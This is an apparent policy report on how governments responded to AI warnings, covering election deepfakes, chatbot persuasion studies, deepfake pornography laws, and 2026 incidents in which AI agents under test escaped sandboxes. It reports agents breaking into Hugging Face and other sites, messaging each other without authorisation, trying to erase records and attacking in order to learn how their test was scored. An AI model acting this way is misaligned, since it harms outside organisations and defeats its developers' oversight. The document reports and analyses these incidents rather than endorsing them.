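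Governor Newsom signed California's ban on election deepfakes in September 2024, after Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a fake campaign advert with a copy of Kamala Harris's voice. Kohls sued, and on 2 October, about two weeks after the signing, federal judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much deliberate lying. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. According to the leading opinion, the remedy for false speech is true speech. Stewart and Littau (2026) conclude in *The Right to Lie with AI?* that this ruling strongly protects false political speech, including speech produced with AI.

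Mendez reasoned similarly that people could answer a deepfake with the facts and that existing law let candidates sue for defamation. He also objected to the label California required on parodies, which was so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck the law down permanently. He also struck down a companion law that would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes, because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

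This reasoning is weakest when a fake appears the night before a vote, because true speech has little time to counter it. A narrower law against fakes about how to vote might survive in court, since the Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may ban messages meant to mislead people on that subject. But R Street found that nearly all the state laws protected candidates and ignored fakes about the voting process.

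In January 2025, a judge rejected an early challenge to Minnesota's ban on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the ban was constitutional. She also threw out a statement from the state's misinformation expert that cited articles ChatGPT had made up.

### Counting the deepfakes of 2024

After the predicted flood of deepfakes failed to appear, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reports that they found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters.

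For each of the other 39, they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for example by using an actor or a video editor. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found seven times as many "cheap fakes" (ordinary edits and clips out of context) as AI fakes in its collection of misinformation about the American election.

The review's database contains only cases that somebody noticed, and another list, from the German Marshall Fund, had 133 cases. Neither measures how many people believed a fake or changed their vote because of one. The warning was about scale, and a few hundred dollars per fake is a lot for someone who wants thousands, so the cost estimate is less reassuring than it looks. Kapoor and Narayanan argue more convincingly that extra fakes mostly reach people who already agree with their message, because those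 people seek them out.

Britain's Alan Turing Institute reached a similar conclusion by tracking individual elections. It counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election and 11 in that year's European and French elections combined, and found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. Its count would miss fakes that spread through private messages, and can't show whether the viral cases changed votes.

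The most troubling case came earlier, two days before Slovakia's September 2023 election, when a fake recording of an opposition leader apparently discussing how to rig the vote spread online. His party lost. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, from EDMO, an EU-funded network that monitors disinformation, suggests that audio deepfakes might have shifted votes to the winning party, Smer, but nobody has shown that they did.

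### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Deepfakes became more common in 2025, but their targets often won. A fake video showing Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential race caused considerable confusion, but she was elected. In New York, Andrew Cuomo posted and then deleted a deepfake advert attacking Zohran Mamdani, who beat him, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). During Canada's federal election, a network of Facebook pages advertising deepfaked political content grew from more than 40 pages to 83 in a week, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*.

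Then American campaigns started buying AI adverts in bulk. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found only about $50,000 of spending on them in the whole 2024 campaign. Its running totals for 2026 were very different:

| Count in 2026 | AI adverts found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
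| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Nearly 300 | Over $187 million |

Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) says staff identified AI adverts by looking for AI labels, news reports and suspicious images. They consider the totals an undercount because much AI use is invisible. But the totals also include adverts that used AI without faking anyone's words or actions, so the $187 million covers more than deepfakes.

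Some of the adverts matched what forecasters had described. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released a video in which James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, seemed to speak to the camera. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that he had never filmed it. Another advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

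Talarico and El-Sayed both won. More than 90% of the spending on the adverts supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The adverts may still have helped Republicans, because the Democrats won by a landslide and might have won by more without them. Strategists in both parties thought the adverts had made little difference, partly because so many were absurd, such as one that showed El-Sayed and his allies hiding inside a Trojan horse.

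Foreign governments had little success either. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes three groups of accounts linked to China that attracted attention mostly from one another, and a Russian operation that published more than 150,000 posts on X. There was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems, although some operations may still be undiscovered.

### Chatbots that argue

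A chatbot can answer a person's own objections, and experiments in 2026 suggest that this changes minds more effectively than showing everyone the same deepfake.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either a human or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

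The models seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence.

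When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot would lead 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation of about seven minutes made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other. The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

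Neither paper measured votes. Signing a petition takes only a minute, and the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot, whereas a voter can leave the chat. Rival campaigns could also use the same models and partly cancel out each other's effects. If the petition results carry over to elections at all, chatbots may be more useful for getting supporters to vote than for converting opponents.

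### Wrong, early or defeated by preparation?

Defenders of the 2024 forecast can argue that it failed because people prepared, since acting on a warning may prevent the harm that would have shown it was right. There is some evidence of deterrence. An Indian deepfake maker told reporters that he had seen few deepfakes in his country's election because "everybody's afraid of legal notices", according to Michigan Public (2024). A November 2025 study that PolitiFact cites found that campaigns had been wary of AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and public.

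But the midterms were a rough test of what happens with less protection. The federal government had scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, Meta and other platforms had cut their safety staff, and California's ban was gone. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that only 27% of the AI adverts found by October carried a label. Chatbots' safeguards were also patchy. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, could not recognise AI-made images, even ones they had created themselves. The vote still passed without major disruption. The test was imperfect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had set up election units and OpenAI had stopped an Iranian operation. Even so, the result makes it hard to give the 2024 laws much credit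 for preventing disruption.

The forecast looks better if it is treated as early. Campaigns started using fabricated video on a large scale two years later than forecast. They had more reason to by then, since one advert maker said that AI had cut the price of a $2 million scene to about $200,000. But there has been no visible effect on results, and calling that part of the forecast early can become an excuse. The R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* accepted that the effects in 2024 had been far smaller than people feared, then raised the possibility that larger effects would come in 2026. After the midterms, a Republican strategist told NPR that by 2028 voters would not be able to tell real from fake. People had voiced much the same fear before the American election of 2020. Anyone who moves the date again should say what result would prove the forecast wrong.

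The forecast's most important claim, that fakes would mislead enough voters to affect elections, was probably wrong. The forecasters were right about what the technology could do, but they assumed that a convincing fake would change votes. AI played little part in spreading two of the biggest false stories of the 2024 American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

Deepfakes could still be causing a different harm. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat was a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot measure. Fakes also make it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings. Ahmed's worry is reasonable, but loud warnings about deepfakes may also reduce trust, and it would be difficult to separate the two effects.

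This false alarm did little harm compared with others. Adding a label is a very small burden for a campaign, but the bans were more serious because California's also covered satire.

### The people deepfakes did hurt

While officials worried about deepfakes misleading voters, most deepfakes were pornographic. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% as pornography made without the consent of the people shown, nearly all of them women. Later tools needed only one photograph, and schoolboys began using them to make fake nudes of their classmates. Such an image can humiliate a girl even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

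Elliston Berry was 14 when a boy at her Texas school made and shared fake nude pictures of her in 2023. Her family struggled for months to get them taken down. Her case helped lead to the Take It Down Act, which passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

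Civil liberties groups object that platforms facing this deadline will delete lawful pictures and that people will file false requests to silence critics. The risk is real, because the Act has few safeguards against false requests. But it covers a much narrower kind of material than the election bans did, and correcting the record does little to help the person in the picture.

Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, got it to produce sexualised pictures of real women and children. That July, EU legislators added to the AI Act a ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or sexual images of children. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

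## AI in 2026: the response after agents broke into outside systems

The warnings of 2023 that AI systems might act outside human control had no firm date, unlike the forecast about election deepfakes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. American politicians could now cite real incidents as well as forecasts, but by early December Congress had not passed a law in response.

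These agents could do far more than the chatbots of 2023. The research group METR rates a model by how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks the model can complete half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that leading models now also write their own internal code. By Anthropic's own count in *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025.

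### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that they also tried to erase the record of their actions. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

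More cases emerged over the following weeks. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups said in September that the agents had used at least ten other sites to pass messages. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked an Australian government data portal. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests since April, and in September it reported a fourth incident.

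### How the forecasts of 2023 held up

Experts had warned that AI would help attackers break into networks and that people might lose control of capable systems. Both happened in the attack on Hugging Face, which no human had ordered. The agents acted without permission, worked together and tried to hide their actions. OpenAI traced the attack to them only after Hugging Face had announced it.

The worst forecasts did not come true. Nobody has reported any deaths from the 2026 incidents, or a system that spread copies of itself so that nobody could switch it off. The agents also seem to have had a much narrower aim than gaining power. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

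Few people had described how testing itself might cause the harm. Most of the proposals and measures of 2023, including the companies' promises and Britain's new institute, treated testing as the safeguard. But testing whether a model can hack requires asking it to hack, and if the test environment has a gap, the model could attack systems outside it.

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1975 were worried about laboratory accidents, and the first rules dealt mainly with containment. AI companies and governments had written a great deal about what to test models for, but much less about how to contain them during tests. The research exemption in Europe's AI Act left a similar gap.

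### Were these only faulty tests?

A sceptic can blame all of this on bad engineering. The Anadolu Agency's report on Anthropic's disclosure describes the tests as misconfigured. On this view, engineers told a program to break into computers and left a connection open, and the program broke into the wrong ones. The remedy would be more careful engineering, and we could learn little from the incidents about the models that companies release publicly with safeguards in place.

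This account fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's. A gap in the test environment explains how OpenAI's agents got out, but not why they exchanged unauthorised messages or tried to erase the record. Britain's AI Security Institute also found unauthorised attacks when it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with no real network to escape to. The model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so the figure doesn't show how the public version behaves.

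The sceptical reading, which blames misconfigured tests, is also less reassuring than it sounds, because two leading companies made several such mistakes over a few months. On 20 September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions during training, the Press Trust of India reported. If careful companies keep making this mistake, the public has a reason to want someone else to check how they contain their agents.

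Geoffrey Hinton called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". The comparison vastly exaggerates the damage, but it is apt in one way, because the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test.

### Washington from June to October

The Trump administration's first measure came before the attack on Hugging Face. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before public release, apparently because of their hacking abilities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Officials introduced the scheme in early August. The Straits Times reports that its terms were unclear and that industry observers doubted it would have much force. In any case, a check before release would not prevent a break-in during a company's own tests.

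On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to increase their models' abilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Of the four, only Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter.

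Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Hinton, the campaigner Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan notes that nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak, a sharp change from the 2023 hearings. That week Hinton gave members of Congress his personal judgement that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. He pointed out that researchers who once expected superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) in 30 or 50 years now often expected it within a few.

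On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the US lose the race to China. He wanted Congress to meet with the companies' top executives instead. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, also a Republican, called for a special session on AI. But the House had only four working days left before it recessed for the midterm campaign, and none of the bills was close to passing.

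Johnson's concern about haste was reasonable, since the government's rushed response to swine flu in 1976 had gone badly. But Congress didn't have to choose between an emergency law and no law. Two of the main bills had been before the House since July, and Congress could have considered a simple requirement to report incidents without settling anything else.

### The Accord and its four layers

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the name that Trump told federal agencies the same day to use for all AI. The Accord fills a single page, and Crowell & Moring list four layers of control that the companies promised to adopt:

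- Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any faults.
- An independent outside auditor to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

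The first layer covers training as well as release, so it deals directly with what went wrong that summer. With its outside auditor, the Accord improves on the promises Biden obtained in 2023. But it is just as voluntary, and it gives no official the power to act if an auditor finds a serious fault. The text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to claims that they are restricting competition. Private plaintiffs have already sued over their alleged agreement to slow development. Asking rivals to restrain themselves creates this legal risk, and a law that imposed the same duties on all of them would probably avoid much of it.

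On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. They have 120 days to consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others and report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

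Sunstein suggests that a response should grow with the evidence. By that standard, a voluntary review was reasonable in June, when the worry was still mainly about what models might do. By late September, the companies had admitted to a series of break-ins. The administration did not require them to report such cases, which would have been the obvious next step.

### Three bills in Congress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They had circulated a draft before the Hugging Face attack, but the attack became an argument for the bill. In a statement from Obernolte's office, one co-sponsor pointed out that an advanced system had escaped its developer's test environment that week. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. In September,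 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

| Bill | Main duty | Who enforces it | What triggers the strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Assess risks, report incidents, accept outside audits | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the technical means to shut a system down | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents caused by AI |
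| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Build no superintelligence, and pause advanced development | Criminal courts, with up to 20 years in prison | A system's abilities |

The Frontier Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's law. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess their safety work and give it access to their unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, and a company that disobeyed would face penalties.

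This power is broader than Europe's in one respect, because it extends to a company's development and internal use of a model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It could therefore apply while the model is still in testing. But the bill sets a high threshold, counting a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The Hugging Face attack might not have met that threshold, although the developer would have had to report it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, so a similar one could be over before the 72 hours were up.

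The AI Kill Switch Act would require less. Companies would have to be able to turn off their own AI products, a duty that is easy to defend because a company that can't do this has a serious problem anyway. But the ability helps only if somebody notices that something is wrong, and OpenAI did not know for days that its agents were behind the attack. The government could order a shutdown only after a catastrophic incident, so this part of the bill responds to harm more than to a warning.

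The proposed U.S. ban would outlaw superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place to protect the public. This is close to what Richard Stewart calls the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares the ban's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

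The definition will be difficult to apply. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Some 2026 models arguably meet the first two. If one criterion were enough, the ban would cover products already on sale. If a system had to meet all of them, officials might not know that the ban applied until a model had resisted shutdown.

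Other bills respond more narrowly to the summer's events. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them, as would Trahan's CLAIM Act. A right to sue lets companies decide how to contain their agents, and it applies whether or not anyone predicted the form of the attack. It would do little to help victims who never learn whose agent was responsible.

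### After the midterms

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

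This is weaker support for safety laws than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their demand for electricity and water. In a more direct poll by AP and the research organisation NORC in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", but even from that result legislators can't tell which bill people want.

Trump also has two years left in office and can veto what the new Congress passes. AP reported on 4 December that several drafts of a law were circulating but that legislators had not agreed on its core provisions. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch. Democrats also had not decided who would handle AI. Lau and colleagues describe incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take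 over part of their jurisdiction. A new cross-party caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress, but it cannot compel companies to hand over records.

The newer proposals go further than those from the summer. Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act to widen incident reporting and to require audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require companies to report promptly when they lose control of an agent, which would cover break-ins that California's law may miss. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until a set of federal safeguards exists. The bill would also set criminal penalties for employees who disable safety features.

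### Should Congress override the states?

Much of the dispute in Washington is about whether the states or the federal government should make the rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these executive actions is a statute.

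*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a June House draft under which federal law would have overridden state law for three years. The Frontier Act as introduced was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect states' general laws or their rules for people who use AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one.

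Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argues that firms need one set of requirements they can follow in all 50 states. His group estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The concern about differing state rules has some basis, since states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025.

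At a debate on 1 December, Schruers warned that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair complaint about some state laws, such as those on checking users' ages, but it hardly applies to the Frontier Act, since a small business can't afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same audience that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government. This division is sensible, but only once Congress has passed a law. Until then, blocking the state laws would remove the only compulsory American rules on catastrophic AI risk. A federal floor would avoid that danger, but it would duplicate some paperwork,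 and somebody would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

### Would slowing down lose a race with China?

Johnson's warning about China depends on several assumptions. China would have to keep going at full speed if America slowed down. America's lead would have to be large enough to matter and possible to keep, and safety rules would have to use up much of it. A Chinese lead would also have to be more dangerous than whatever American companies might release or let loose in their hurry.

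In November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead in AI because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the best model can find weaknesses that other models miss, it matters a great deal whether defenders get it before attackers do.

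In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) accepts national security as the goal but argues that abandoning safety rules would not achieve it. He observes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up its safeguards gains only a brief advantage. Someone else could see the same figure as a reason to hurry, because a small lead is easy to lose. His evidence predates the models of 2026.

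Abiri then argues that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. He cites research that has generally found environmental rules to have small effects on competitiveness. That is encouraging, but a factory that spends a year fitting filters loses less than an AI company that spends a year waiting for a permit. His last and strongest argument is that loosely controlled models also endanger the country that builds them, since they can spread the means to make biological weapons or escape from their developers. The break-ins of 2026, which happened after he wrote this, support the point about escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company that was trying to stay ahead.

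The race argument is also much stronger against some bills than others. Incident reports take up some employees' time, and audits take more, but neither stops a company from training its next model, so they are unlikely to make America lose the race. Under a pause such as Sanders proposes, America could lose its lead unless China paused too. His supporters reply that nobody would benefit from winning if the winner couldn't control what it had built. Stuart Russell compares the effort to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. How convincing the supporters' reply is depends on how likely one thinks a loss of control is, and experts disagree widely about that.

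America can also protect its lead by making it harder for China to get advanced chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, both want tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill, after a scandal over suspected Chinese spying around the chip maker Nvidia. Such controls may push China to develop its own chips, though Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. A politician worried about the race can support chip controls and still vote for audits.

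### Australia, Britain and the talks with China

Most governments have no leading AI company to regulate. Australia could improve the security of the data portal that OpenAI's agents hacked, but containing the agents was up to OpenAI, in California. Britain's only laboratory comparable to the American ones is Google DeepMind, but its government has experienced testers. Its AI Security Institute produced some of the best public evidence on how GPT-6 Astra behaved. British ministers offered less on legislation. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier models, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

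At a summit in Washington in September, U.S. President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The channel could help in a case like that of the Australian portal. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network during a test, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the two governments had defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end. A hotline is also little use if the company doesn't yet know its agents are responsible, as OpenAI didn't for several days in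 July.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump is willing to talk because he is confident that America is ahead. If Chan is right, the lead that Johnson wants to protect also makes negotiation possible, which would be a reason to ask China for mutual limits before the lead disappears.

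## What turned warnings into government action

In March 1976 President Ford asked Congress to pay for vaccinating the whole country, two weeks after a committee met to discuss a single outbreak. In 2026 Congress had a series of real break-ins to respond to, and by early December it had passed no law. The standing of the experts doesn't explain the difference, since leading scientists gave both warnings. The other circumstances of the eight cases varied a great deal:

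| Case | Who warned, and how | Agreement among experts | Cost of acting | Incident | What government did, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Physiologists and doctors, through letters, the press and a federal conference | Split, largely between university and company scientists | High for the makers | Twelve workers dead by late 1924 | Local bans soon after the deaths, federal clearance in January 1926, national limits in the 1970s |
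| Recombinant DNA | Biologists in the field, through published letters | Broad agreement on a temporary halt | Delayed research, costly laboratories | None | Federal guidelines two years after the 1974 letter |
| Ozone layer | Two chemists in a journal, then scientific panels | Agreement on the chemistry, changing estimates of the loss | Low for spray cans, higher for refrigerators | Antarctic hole, reported in 1985 | American spray-can ban after four years, treaty after 13 |
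| Swine flu | Federal health officials, through a memo | Unanimous in public, with private doubts | $135 million | One death and 13 confirmed cases | Presidential decision within six weeks of identifying the virus |
| AI, 2023 to early 2025 | Researchers and company heads, through open letters and private meetings | Divided on extinction | Low, for tests and reports | None | Company promises after four months, executive order after seven, repeal in January 2025 |
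| AI laws | Researchers, through hearings and advisory reports | Divided on strict rules | Low for disclosure, higher for release bans | None behind the rules on catastrophic risk | EU chapter agreed about a year after ChatGPT's release, California law 19 months after the first bill |
| Election deepfakes | Officials, academics and the World Economic Forum, mainly through reports and the press | Divided | Low for labels, higher for bans | Fake Biden call, January 2024 | Laws in 15 states within the year |
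| AI in 2026 | Company heads, researchers and former staff, through essays and briefings | Divided on the worst outcomes | Low for incident reports, high for a pause | Break-ins by AI agents | Voluntary accord in under 11 weeks, no federal law by early December |

Eight cases can show that a factor was not needed for action or was not enough to cause it, but not how much each factor contributed, because several usually changed together.

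### Experts inside government

Officials who don't understand a technical problem may not know which outcome would serve their country best. In *Introduction*, Haas (1992) argues that they then turn to experts who can explain what causes what, and that these experts can change what a government wants. To count as an epistemic community, the experts must share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal, so a group of scientists who share only a worry doesn't qualify. Such communities gain lasting influence when their members hold power inside ministries and international organisations.

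The ozone treaty fits this account well, and so do the recombinant DNA guidelines, which came from the agency that funded the biologists. The swine flu programme also fits, because a network of health officials and vaccine specialists agreed on a plan and got it to the president within days. Haas's theory is about how experts gain influence, so it applies equally to experts who turn out to be wrong.

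The theory explains the election deepfake laws less well. Fifteen states passed them in one year on a forecast that some specialists had disputed from the start, and no organised network of experts seems to have been behind them. The response in 2026 is also hard to explain with the theory, because the American and British governments by then employed their own AI testers and Congress still did not act. Haas partly anticipates this by citing a study of economic planning after the Second World War, in which specialists could agree only on matters outside the main political fights. AI was further from those fights in 2023 than in 2026, an election year when voters were angry about data centres.

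Haas also says officials need experts to describe how a process works more than they need the probability of a single event. The ozone chemists could set out four chemical steps and measure each one. The researchers who warned of extinction in 2023 had an argument but no such measurements, so officials had less to act on, even if they trusted the experts completely.

### Political openings

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in Washington in the 1970s about how issues reached the top of the government's agenda. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions mostly develop separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before any politician wants it. A law becomes possible when someone brings the three together during a brief opening, such as the months after an election or a disaster.

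The EU's AI Act was already before the European Parliament when ChatGPT made general-purpose AI models an urgent subject, so legislators could add a chapter on them instead of starting a new law. Political openings also help people who want to remove rules. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 allowed opponents of Biden's executive order on AI to get it revoked on his first day.

Recombinant DNA is harder to explain this way, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could write its own guidelines without waiting for a political opportunity in Congress. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none of them.

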